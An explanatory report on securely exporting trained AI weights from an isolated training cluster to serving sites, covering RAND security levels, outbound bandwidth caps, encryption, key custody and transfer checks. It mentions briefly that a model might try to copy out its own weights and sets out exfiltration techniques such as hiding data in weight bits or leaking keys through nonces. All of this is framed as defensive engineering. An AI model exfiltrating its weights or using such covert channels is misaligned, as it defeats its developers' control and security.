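# Moving trained AI weights from an isolated training cluster to the data centers that serve them

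## Why trained weights have to leave an isolated cluster

A large trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with the weights, compatible software and enough computing power can run the model. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint sometimes also includes extra data needed to resume training but not to answer questions.

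The most capable models cost a great deal to train and very little to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and put the computing cost of using a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought a thief might infer it from the weights. The stolen copy runs outside the developer's monitoring, and whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers. A leak can't be reversed, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked.

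A developer who takes this threat seriously would train the model in a training enclave, an isolated group of machines where the weights exist unencrypted and from which very little data can get out. But RAND noted that common uses require a model to be available online around the clock, usually through a programming interface, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. A popular model also runs as many copies at once, on more machines than one cluster can usually spare, because the developer needs the cluster to train the next model. The copies therefore run at serving sites, data centers that load the weights to answer requests. Some of these sites may be abroad. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 points to a US policy, set out in July 2025, of promoting American chips and data centers in partner countries. For any of these sites to work,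 a usable copy of the weights has to cross the enclave's boundary. In this report, "export" means an authorized crossing of that boundary and has nothing to do with trade law.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

RAND sorts defenses by the attacker they should stop. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are cumulative, so that a system at SL4 also has every measure of the levels below. The rules on copying and moving weights tighten along the way:

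| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | An example of its rules on weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypt weights in storage and on untrusted networks, as far as practicable |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Several people, one of them a key executive, approve every full copy |
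| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits yearly output to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | At most 50 GB a month leaves the isolated network, with an exception for the weights themselves |

The specialists whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND therefore defines SL5 modestly, as a system that one could plausibly claim would stop most such operations. In 2024 it judged that level out of reach.

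The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators, is trying to turn that top level into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. Such an attacker probably knows of several software flaws that nobody else has found, and may have recruited an employee. The draft adds a less familiar threat, that the model itself might try to copy its own weights out, but leaves specific measures against that to later versions.

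AI companies were some way from this standard in May 2025, when Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She called the estimate her own because no company publishes its security level.

### One-way inflow and the outbound cap

During a training run, the cluster takes in terabytes of text and code but needs to send out far less data, mostly logs and test results. Designers can take advantage of this imbalance by isolating the cluster with one device for incoming data and another for outgoing data.

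Inbound data can pass through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel only one way. In the usual optical design, the outer side has a light source and no detector, and the inner side has a detector and no light source, so no signal can return along the same path. RAND describes a server of this general kind, with an input-only interface through which researchers upload code and data. A diode does not stop poisoned training data or malicious code from coming in, so Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated adversary.

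An outbound cap is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, set so low that copying the weights out would take too long. It can be as simple as a low-bandwidth cable. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft. An intruder who controls every computer in the enclave still cannot send data out faster than the cap allows, and neither can a disloyal engineer or a misbehaving model. Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the hard limit that remains when monitoring and every other defense has failed.

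They say, however, that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. They don't name a rate for the cap and list it as an open question. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for ordinary work.

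### What the cap buys, in days

Take a model with one trillion parameters (single weights) at one byte each. It fills 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to move it is the number of bits divided by the rate of the channel:

time in seconds = (8 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (rate in bits per second)

At 1 Mbit/s, the copy takes about 93 days. At 100 Gbit/s, a common speed for networks inside data centers, it takes 80 seconds. To export the model in one hour, the developer needs a channel of about 2.2 Gbit/s, more than two thousand times faster than the 1 Mbit/s line.

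The table sets these rates beside the limits that RAND suggested, converted for the same 1 TB model.

| Outbound rate | Where the rate comes from | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 kbit/s | RAND's SL3 example, 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 29 years |
| 13 kbit/s | RAND's SL4 example, 5 percent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 154 kbit/s | RAND's SL5 limit, 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |
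| 1 Mbit/s | Illustrative cap | 93 days | 9 days |
| 2.2 Gbit/s | Export in one hour | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | Fast data center link | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |

The SL5 row covers everything that leaves, including drives and paper, so it looks looser than the SL4 row. The SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5.

The last column is there because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which would halve the 1 TB. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts to process each token, and RAND thinks that a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. On that assumption, a 1 Mbit/s cap delays a thief by nine days. That may be long enough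 for a security team that is already looking, but it is a poor guarantee against a theft that nobody has detected. The 1 Mbit/s cap is also nearly 80 times the rate that RAND's SL4 example would allow for a model of this size.

### Why a channel for exports is also a channel for theft

No developer could export a model through a cap like this on a useful schedule. At the SL4 rate, the export would take twenty years. Raising the cap enough to finish in a week (about 13 Mbit/s) would also let a thief steal the weights in a week.

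Suppose the developer keeps the slow cap for everyday traffic and adds a separate 2.2 Gbit/s link for exports only. If software keeps the link closed between exports, the weights' protection depends on that software, and the SL5 draft describes an attacker who is very good at defeating software. It is safer for staff to plug the link in by hand for an hour and unplug it afterwards, because the attacker then has to strike within that hour or trick somebody into plugging it in at another time. But a theft during the hour would look much like the export itself, since both send out a terabyte of unreadable data at full speed, so an alarm for unusual volumes would not detect it.

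Carrying the weights out by hand on a drive poses the same difficulty. For ordinary data leaving an SL5 network, RAND would permit only storage devices that hold at most a hundredth of the weights, here 10 GB. A drive large enough for all the weights would exceed that limit a hundredfold. RAND makes an exception for the weights, but they may leave only inside a machine-learning version of a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them. The new version would hold the weights, run the model inside its case and have no function for outputting the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device.

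Exporting the weights therefore gives up the only defense that would stop a thief even if nobody noticed them. A developer can lower the risk by keeping exports rare and short and having several people watch them, but an undetected thief could still succeed. The remaining protection is encryption, which can make the weights unreadable to anyone but the intended recipient.

### What the draft SL5 standard allows

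Thiergart and colleagues place the most valuable models in "weight enclaves", which contain every system with direct access to the weights, whether it trains the model, runs it or studies its inner workings. In their scheme, a training enclave is one weight enclave, and a serving site for the same model would have to be another. A wider SL5 network surrounds the enclaves. Staff use it for research and other work, and it has no connection to the outside world.

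Three of their rules directly affect exports. Each weight enclave must be in a single physical facility. Enclaves at different facilities may not have a direct network connection. Any transfer too large for the outbound cap must travel on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards", which they do not describe further. A separate rule requires two authorized people for operations on the weights, including at least one custodian with the highest level of vetting.

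The ban on links between enclaves is stricter than the rule for the wider network. That rule allows connections between facilities if the traffic passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. For enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues list as unresolved whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryptors in series. They also acknowledge that, under the media rule, training one model across several sites might become infeasible or require something like a daily delivery of drives. Exporting weights is easier because it happens once per model version and site.

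The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is still an early draft. The web copy gives June 4, 2026 as its update date but has the same version number, 0.1, as the March draft. The standard's page on enclaves, *Isolation of System Components*, repeats the transfer rule word for word. The standard extends the catalog of security controls published by NIST, the US standards institute, and was on the program of a workshop on AI data center security at NIST in July 2026 (NIST, 2026).

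For a company that sells access to its models, the draft's largest gap is that it covers only training, development and internal deployment, and gives no guidance on offering a model to the public at SL5. NIST's catalog covers how an organization separates its publicly accessible systems from the rest, but Thiergart and colleagues say this does not apply because an SL5 network has no such systems. Their main case is a company close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

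Others have left the same gap. RAND wrote in 2024 that supporting models in production at SL5 needed more research and development, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether inference (running the trained model to produce answers) could continue at SL5 at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is the most direct attempt at an answer. It proposes SL5 facilities built specifically for inference, with strict partitions and data diodes inside. Such a facility would protect the weights once they arrived, but they would still have to be moved there from the training cluster.

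### Keys, trusted hardware and attestation

Designs for that journey combine encryption with two kinds of hardware protection.

Encryption makes the weights useless without a key, a secret number that is typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. In practice, a data key encrypts the weights and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. A developer can then admit a second serving site by wrapping the small data key again, without re-encrypting the terabyte of weights. A key service holds the wrapping keys and controls which machines may have the weights decrypted. Once an encrypted copy is outside the enclave, an attacker needs only the 32-byte key to read it. An outbound cap that would delay the theft of the weights for centuries doesn't protect the key, because even at 400 KB an hour, the slowest rate in the table above, 32 bytes get out in about a third of a second.

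A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read its contents. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but the data must be decrypted before a processor can compute on it. A TEE is meant to protect the data during that computation. RAND calls for TEEs to protect weights from SL4 upward. It requires that the encryption key be generated inside the TEE and stay there, that the TEE run only code the developer has audited and signed beforehand, and that this code output only the model's answers. The TEE must also resist physical attack, which the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not.

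Attestation lets a remote party check a machine before trusting it. As the machine starts, its hardware measures the software it loads and signs the measurements with a key that never leaves the chip. The key service compares the signed measurements with a list of approved devices and software, and releases the data key only if they match. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips in a weight enclave to be able to do this without relying on the host computer, since an attacker may control it. The signed measurements can be trusted only as far as the signing key is secret and the chip's maker is honest.

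A developer can serve a model trained in isolation in one of two ways. It can send an encrypted copy of the weights to the serving site and keep control of the key. The security of the weights then depends on the key service, the attesting hardware and the site that receives them. Or it can leave the weights in the isolated cluster and send users' requests there. No copy of the weights leaves in that case, but the answers to users have to go out through the same channel that was kept narrow to stop the weights from leaving.

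## Preparing and encrypting a copy for export

Before a copy leaves the training enclave, the developer strips a training checkpoint down to what a serving site needs, has custodians approve the result, and encrypts it.

### What goes into the package

A training checkpoint is far bigger than the model it produces. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe the usual setup. The cluster stores a master copy of each weight as a 32-bit number (FP32) and rounds it to 16 bits (the BF16 format) or fewer each time the model computes. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, stores more 32-bit numbers. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two per weight, which track the recent size and direction of the adjustments. For a model with a trillion parameters, the sizes are:

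| Item | Bytes per weight | Size | Does a serving site need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 master weights | 4 | 4 TB | No |
| Adam's two numbers | 8 | 8 TB | No |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB | Only if it serves at 16 bits |
| 8-bit weights | 1 | 1 TB | Only if it serves at 8 bits |
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | Only if it serves at 4 bits |

The first two rows make up a 12 TB checkpoint, and the developer can leave both out of the export. That makes the export twelve times smaller and keeps a thief from resuming the training run exactly where it stopped. The thief could still train the model further by starting a new optimizer on the rounded weights.

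The training code and data also stay in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues list AI research and software among the assets that SL5 should protect, because they could help an adversary build a comparable model.

Along with the weights, the serving site needs a configuration, which gives the number and size of the model's layers, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a system in which the architecture is as secret as the weights and the model's developer encrypts both. The program that loads the model at the serving site is normally not encrypted, so an attacker could reverse-engineer it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want that program to contain no details of any particular model.

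The developer has to assemble the file before encrypting it. A large training cluster spreads the weights over many machines, so software must gather the pieces and convert them to the format the serving chips use. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source training system that gathers the pieces, converts and rounds them if necessary, and sends them on.

One model may need several such files. elsiejang1 describes a developer that runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and notes that each has a different security architecture. Different chips can also work best with different number formats and memory layouts. Converting the weights inside the training enclave is safer than exporting one standard file and converting it at each site, because the outbound cap still applies while the conversion code runs. Converting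 at each site would also mean that more code there handles decrypted weights. However, converting in the enclave gives custodians more files to approve.

### How often a model has to leave

Anthropic's releases illustrate the pace. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026 and will stay available until at least June 9, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. If the company allows a year for its other models too, they came out one year before the earliest retirement dates in its *Model deprecations*. That would put Opus 4.8 in May; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June; Opus 5 in July; Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September; and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. An earlier version of the list adds Opus 4.6 in February, and Mythos Preview had a limited release in April.

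That makes eleven names, but probably fewer sets of weights. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as identical except for Fable's restrictions on topics such as security and biology. If each Fable and Mythos pair shares its weights, there were at least eight sets between February 5 and November 9, or about one every 40 days. A developer that kept this schedule and used three chip formats would prepare at least 24 files a year.

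Some of these exports could be much smaller than the full model. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is updated to favor the attempts that scored well. Developers often generate the attempts on separate machines, which need the new weights after every step or every few steps. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run spread over several locations in which each 62 GB transfer took an average of 14 minutes. Engineers therefore looked for a way to send only the changes to the weights.

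Miahi and Belilovsky measured five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights did not change at all from one training step to the next. The optimizer adjusts almost all the master weights, but most of these adjustments are lost when the weights are rounded to BF16, the 16-bit format. A change shows up in BF16 only if it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.0004 for a weight of 0.1. A typical step in this kind of training is around 0.000003, about 130 times smaller. The master copy accumulates these small steps until the rounded value changes.

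Miahi and Belilovsky used this to train a 7-billion-parameter model over the public internet. Their patches, which contained only the changed weights and their positions, averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model. Checksums confirmed that every receiving machine rebuilt exactly the same weights. Hu and colleagues project a patch of about 31 GB for a 671-billion-parameter model whose full copy is 1,342 GB. Even fewer of the stored weights change in coarser number formats. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found only 0.07 percent of the weights changed per step at 8 bits.

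A new release, however, differs from the last one by thousands of training steps. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after the whole reinforcement learning stage and found that between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights had stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its V3 base model in over 8,000 steps, the figure was 86 percent. These figures somewhat overstate how many weights an exact patch could leave out, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged.

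The table applies these shares to a 1 TB model with 8-bit weights. This assumes that Mukherjee and colleagues' results for 16-bit weights would be similar at 8 bits.

| What separates the two versions | Weights changed | Size of the update | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at RAND's SL5 limit (154 kbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement learning step | 0.07% | 3.3 GB | 7 hours | 2 days |
| A whole reinforcement learning stage, as for R1-Zero | 14% | 265 GB | 25 days | 5 months |
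| Supervised fine-tuning | 85–94% | 1 TB | 93 days | 20 months |
| Training from scratch | All | 1 TB | 93 days | 20 months |

In the first row, each changed weight takes five bytes, four for its position and one for its new value. When 14 percent of the weights change, the patch is smaller if it marks the changes with one bit per weight (125 GB) and then lists the new values (140 GB). After supervised fine-tuning, a patch would be no smaller than the full file.

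### What follows if an update fits under the cap

A developer could export the full model once and then send small updates through the everyday channel, without opening a fast link or carrying a drive each time. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media only for transfers too large for the channel's cap, so their draft seems to allow this. But about 15 single-step patches would use up RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 GB a month. Sending a patch every day would require a cap of at least 0.3 Mbit/s, and at that rate a thief could copy the whole model in ten months.

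Small updates also help an attacker who already has an older version. An attacker who stole last month's model from a serving site and has since broken into the training enclave can compare the two versions there, as the developer does, and send out only the differences. For a change like R1-Zero's, that takes 25 days at 1 Mbit/s instead of 93. The cap therefore protects a new version fully only while the versions it was trained from remain secret. A developer who trains on top of somebody else's published model never has full protection, since the attacker can download the starting point.

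Each patch also works only on the exact version it was made for, so a lost or altered patch spoils every later one. Miahi and Belilovsky send the new values instead of the amounts to add, which prevents rounding errors from building up. The serving site should still check the rebuilt model against a fingerprint from the training enclave.

A small patch needs the same approval as a full export. Changing 14 percent of the weights turned DeepSeek's base model into one that works through problems at length before it answers. A malicious patch could presumably change a model's behavior as much by altering fewer weights.

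### Approving the export

Thiergart and colleagues want cryptography to enforce their rule that two people must authorize any operation on the weights. One method they name is split knowledge, in which nobody holds a complete key. Suppose exports require a signature made with a 256-bit secret K. A device picks a random 256-bit number A for the first custodian and gives the second custodian B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ means flipping each bit of K wherever A has a 1. Neither custodian can learn anything about K from their own number, but together they can recover it by computing A ⊕ B.

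K is whole during signing, so the custodians should combine their shares only inside a hardware security module, which signs and then erases K. A more elaborate scheme can issue three shares, any two of which can reconstruct K, so losing one doesn't block every export. NIST's catalog of controls also suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder.

The custodians cannot inspect a trillion numbers, but they can approve a manifest that lists every file in the package with its size and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, such as the 48 bytes that the SHA-384 algorithm produces, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The manifest should also name the model version, the number format and the permitted destinations. An exact list makes it harder to smuggle out anything else, such as training code, in a terabyte of data that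 nobody can read once it is encrypted.

Custodians can also use hashes to check that the exported model is the one that passed its safety evaluations. The evaluation software records the hash of the weights it loaded, and the custodians compare it with the hash in the manifest. This is simple if the developer evaluated the same file that it will export. If the developer evaluated a 16-bit version and exports an 8-bit one, the hashes can't match, and the 8-bit version may also behave a little differently. It is safest to repeat the evaluations on each format. It takes less work to have two machines convert the evaluated version independently and confirm that they get the same hash. That rules out tampering by one machine but doesn't test how the 8-bit version behaves.

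The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes such a comparison easier. It bans interactive programming in weight enclaves and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs there, so the packaging program is fixed in advance and a second machine can run an identical copy. Each custodian should also read the hashes on a separate device, because an intruder who controlled a shared screen could show both custodians the right hash while they signed the wrong one.

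### Encrypting the file

The packaging machine then encrypts the approved files:

1. It generates a new random 256-bit data key for this export.
2. It cuts each file into numbered parts.
3. It encrypts every part with the data key and a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key.
4. It computes an authentication tag for each part, which also covers the export's identifier, the file's name, the part's number and the total number of parts.
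5. It wraps the data key once for each approved destination and erases the unwrapped key.
6. The custodians sign a final manifest with the hashes of the encrypted parts and the wrapped keys.

The tag in step 4 reveals any change to a part. Because it covers the part's number and the total number of parts, it also reveals reordered parts, missing parts, and parts from an older export. But anyone with the data key can make valid tags, including an attacker who extracts the key at one serving site. The signature in step 6 stops such an attacker from sending forged weights to the other sites.

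Step 5 is a good place for an attack because a compromised packaging program could wrap the key one extra time for the attacker, and the additional entry would look like any other. The custodians should therefore check that the wrapped keys match the list of destinations they approved. The key service controls which machines at a destination may unwrap the key.

Commercial designs already deliver models in encrypted form. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes encrypting and signing the weights as a container image, the standard package for cloud software. The image stays unreadable until it reaches a trusted execution environment (TEE) that has passed attestation. In NVIDIA's reference design for customers' own data centers, the model also arrives fully encrypted.

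### Whether the limits of AES-GCM matter

Steps 3 and 4 usually use AES-GCM, which encrypts data and computes the tags in one operation. NIST standardized it in 2007 in *Special Publication 800-38D*, which limits each encryption operation to about 64 GiB of data, and a model file can exceed that limit.

AES-GCM numbers the data in blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, it combines the nonce, normally 96 bits long, with a 32-bit counter, and the AES cipher turns the result into 16 random-looking bytes that mask the data. A 32-bit counter has 2³² values, two of which can't carry data. The longest message is therefore:

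(2³² − 2) × 128 bits = 2³⁹ − 256 bits ≈ 68.7 GB, or 64 GiB

A 1 TB file is 14.6 times NIST's length limit, so it must be split into at least 15 parts. Developers can enforce the limit in code, as in *cipher*, a proposed change to an encryption library that cites NIST's figure.

In practice, a developer would choose parts much smaller than 64 GiB. The receiver shouldn't use any of a part before checking its tag, and holding 64 GiB in memory until then is awkward. With 1 GiB parts, the file splits into 932, several processors can encrypt parts at the same time, and a failed transfer means resending only one part.

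The other limit is on the number of messages per key. If the software picks its nonces at random, NIST allows at most 2³² messages, because two nonces might match. The chance of a match is roughly q² ÷ 2⁹⁷ for q messages, or about 1 in 2 × 10²³ for 932 parts. Using the part number as the nonce removes this risk, as long as each file has its own key or the nonce also includes a file number.

The total amount of data encrypted under one key also matters, and a draft on such limits from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) covers it. The more blocks a key encrypts, the easier it is to tell the result from random noise. By the standard formula, an attacker's advantage is about s² ÷ 2¹²⁹ for s blocks. A 1 TB file has 6.25 × 10¹⁰ blocks, so the advantage is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

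None of these limits matters in practice for an export with its own data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that developers are more likely than most users to exceed a cipher's limits, because weights are so large and one key might encrypt many models. That is a good reason not to reuse data keys, but even a hundred such exports under one key would stay far below NIST's limit on messages. They also warn that a single stolen key would expose every model it had encrypted, which seems a stronger reason.

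The practical danger is repeating a nonce with the same key. Gueron warns in a draft proposal for a variant of AES-GCM that this can severely compromise both secrecy and integrity. The same key and nonce produce the same masking bytes, so an attacker who combines two encrypted files with XOR cancels the masks and gets the difference between the originals. For two neighboring versions of a model, that difference is almost all zeros and shows which weights changed. An attacker who already has one version can work out the other completely. A nonce could repeat if a packaging job crashed, restarted its numbering and encrypted a newer file with the old key. A restarted job should therefore always generate a new data key.

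NIST is revising the GCM standard. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments on the GCM and GMAC Block Cipher Modes*, it asked about variants for applications that process data at the highest speeds. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* proposes a wider version, wGCM, with 32-byte blocks and a 64-bit counter, which could encrypt a whole model as one message. NIST had not written a draft when it published the second call in June 2026. An exporter does not need to wait for wGCM, because splitting the file into parts works well.

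### Stealing the encrypted copy to read it later

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it acceptable to store encrypted weights in less secure places, such as ordinary cloud storage, because the weights are unreadable without the key. They also warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief keeps the encrypted file until they can decrypt it, perhaps with a stolen key, a mathematical breakthrough or a quantum computer.

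A quantum computer would threaten the wrapped key much more than the encrypted weights. The best known quantum attack on a 256-bit AES key takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, too many to be practical. But many systems wrap keys with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, and a large quantum computer could break both. A thief who had saved the wrapped key along with the encrypted file could then unwrap the key and decrypt the weights.

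The developer can avoid this by wrapping the data key with ML-KEM, a method that NIST standardized in 2024 to resist quantum attacks, preferably combined with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both. Alternatively, staff can carry a 256-bit AES wrapping key to each site in advance, which avoids public-key cryptography. Either way, every later step that sends the data key over a network needs the same protection, because an attacker can record that traffic too.

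For most models, key theft is a more urgent risk than someone breaking the encryption years later. If a developer replaces its best model every few months, a file that becomes readable in fifteen years may be of little use to a thief. A key stolen next month would open a file copied today while the model is still valuable. The developer can't recall the copied file, but it can destroy every copy of the data key once the last site stops serving that version. A developer that has committed to preserving its past models' weights for the long term, as Anthropic has, would need to keep an archive copy under a different key.

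### Protecting the weights before encryption

All of this assumes nobody reads the weights or the data key before encryption is finished. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect the weights until then.

The first is to harden the servers that train and package the model, and to destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted copy exists. Developers can do this with the hardware they have, but destroying every unencrypted copy is hard. Copies may remain in backups, temporary files and the memory of many machines. The developer also needs the weights for research and further training, and has to keep the previous version to compute a patch. Realistically, the developer can delete the stray copies and encrypt the ones it keeps, but the training machines will still hold readable weights.

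The second option is to train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that even the developer's staff never have direct access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for models that need SL4 or SL5, but their paper does not cover its design. This option would require trusted hardware across the entire training cluster, including encrypted links between the chips. Researchers who study a model's inner workings would have to do so through approved programs. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial AI chips do not yet meet the requirements of SL5. They also point out that an attacker might extract the weights by combining several permitted operations, which encryption cannot prevent.

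As a compromise, a developer can train on hardened machines and put only the packaging step inside a TEE or a hardware security module. An intruder in the cluster could still read the weights, but would then have to get a terabyte past the outbound cap. The cap doesn't protect the data key, which is small enough to get through, and an intruder who sent it out could copy the encrypted file on its way to the serving site and decrypt it. The packaging machine is therefore the most urgent one to protect, and a developer can do that long before it can train a whole model inside a TEE. This setup also fits RAND's rule that the encryption key must originate inside a TEE.

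An attacker who has tampered with the protected machine's random number generator could read the weights without making the machine send out anything unusual. The data key may look random but be predictable to the attacker, who then needs only the encrypted file. The developer can guard against this by generating two random numbers on devices from different suppliers and combining them with XOR inside the protected machine. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one device hasn't been tampered with and neither device has access to the other's number before generating its own.

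## Moving the encrypted copy between two protected sites

After the custodians sign the final manifest, the encrypted copy has to reach a serving site that may be thousands of kilometers away, and the developer controls only the sites at each end. Governments move secrets between their own buildings under the same conditions, and their basic rule is to keep unencrypted data inside protected sites and send only encrypted data between them.

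Thiergart and colleagues apply this rule through the layout of their SL5 facilities, which have Red Zones, where staff may process or store protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. A Red Zone is a continuous enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices inside. During an export, the weights would exist unencrypted only in a Red Zone at each end.

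### Sending to an equal site or releasing to a weaker one

A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy, and it is accredited when a responsible authority has approved its protection. Moving data between two domains is fairly routine if both follow the same rules. *Capability Packages*, a set of designs by the US National Security Agency (NSA) for protecting classified data, includes one for linking networks at the same security level. The NSA defines that level by the classification label (such as "top secret"), the compartments (groups of people cleared for a particular subject), and the limits on passing the information on. Two top-secret networks with different compartments would therefore not be at the same level.

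A serving site is equal to the training enclave if it has the same outbound cap, staff vetting, two-person rule and hardware requirements. Sending the weights there changes their location but not the rules they are kept under. Sending them to a site with weaker rules is a release, and someone with the authority to approve it has to decide that the weights may be kept under those rules from then on. Encrypting them for the journey doesn't remove the need for that decision, because the site will decrypt them on arrival.

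Every site that serves the public is less protected than the isolated training cluster by the standards of the SL5 draft, because it is connected to the outside world. Today's commercial exports are therefore releases. A transfer between equally protected sites is possible when a company uses the model only internally, and might become possible for public models if someone builds the SL5 inference facilities that RAND has proposed.

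In government, an authority outside the project accredits a secure facility. Thiergart and colleagues assign accreditation to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, and list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is reason to doubt that it does, because a company that needs a new serving site by a certain date would also declare it ready.

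### What a guard can check in an encrypted file

A cross-domain guard is a device that inspects data at the border between two domains. It can check a message's header and contents and block anything the policy forbids, such as program code or a document with the wrong marking.

A guard can't usefully inspect an encrypted export. Good encryption makes any file look like random bytes, so the guard can't distinguish a terabyte of weights from a terabyte of secret training code. Giving it the data key would allow inspection, but would also put readable weights in a device at the edge of the enclave. Even then, the guard would have little basis for judging a trillion numbers.

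An intruder could hide 125 GB of data in a trillion-parameter model by replacing the lowest bit of every weight. If the weights were in a 16-bit format, the model would probably work almost as well as before, since models still perform decently with far fewer bits per weight.

The developer can get around part of this problem by checking the files just before encryption, inside the same protected device that encrypts them:

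1. The device loads the list of files that the custodians approved, with a hash for every part of every file, and verifies their signatures.
2. It reads one part into its own memory and computes the hash.
3. If the hash matches the list, the device encrypts that same copy from memory. If not, it stops.
4. After the last part, it signs a statement that every part matched.

If one machine checked the files and another encrypted them, an intruder could swap a file in between. Because the device works part by part, it needs only about 1 GiB of protected memory at a time.

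This check proves that the encrypted files are the ones the custodians approved, but those files may already contain hidden data. Comparing the output of two machines that convert the weights independently would reveal data that somebody inserted on one of them during packaging, but not data that was already in the weights when both machines read them.

An attacker who had tampered with the device could also make it leak the 32-byte data key by hiding it in a field that is supposed to look random. Random 12-byte nonces in each of 932 parts would provide about 11 KB, enough to hold the key hundreds of times. If the device uses the part numbers as nonces instead, the nonces have no room for hidden data, and a guard can confirm the numbering without any key.

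Without decrypting the file, a guard can also verify the signatures and the destination. It can check the file's exact length against the manifest, because AES-GCM adds only a 16-byte tag to each part. It can compare each encrypted part with the hashes in the final manifest, so that only ciphertext the custodians have signed for gets through. But the wrapped keys and the signatures can still contain random-looking bytes that no guard can verify.

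### How long each carrier takes

The signed package can travel on drives, over a network link or through a data diode that points outward. The table gives transfer times for the 1 TB model used so far and for 10 TB, which could be one larger model or several models at once.

| Carrier | 1 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Drives, with a 12-hour journey | 13 hours | 13 hours on ten drives, 20 hours on one |
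| Network link at 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Network link at 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Outward diode at 10 Gbit/s | 15 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Outward diode at 25 Gbit/s | 6 minutes | 59 minutes |

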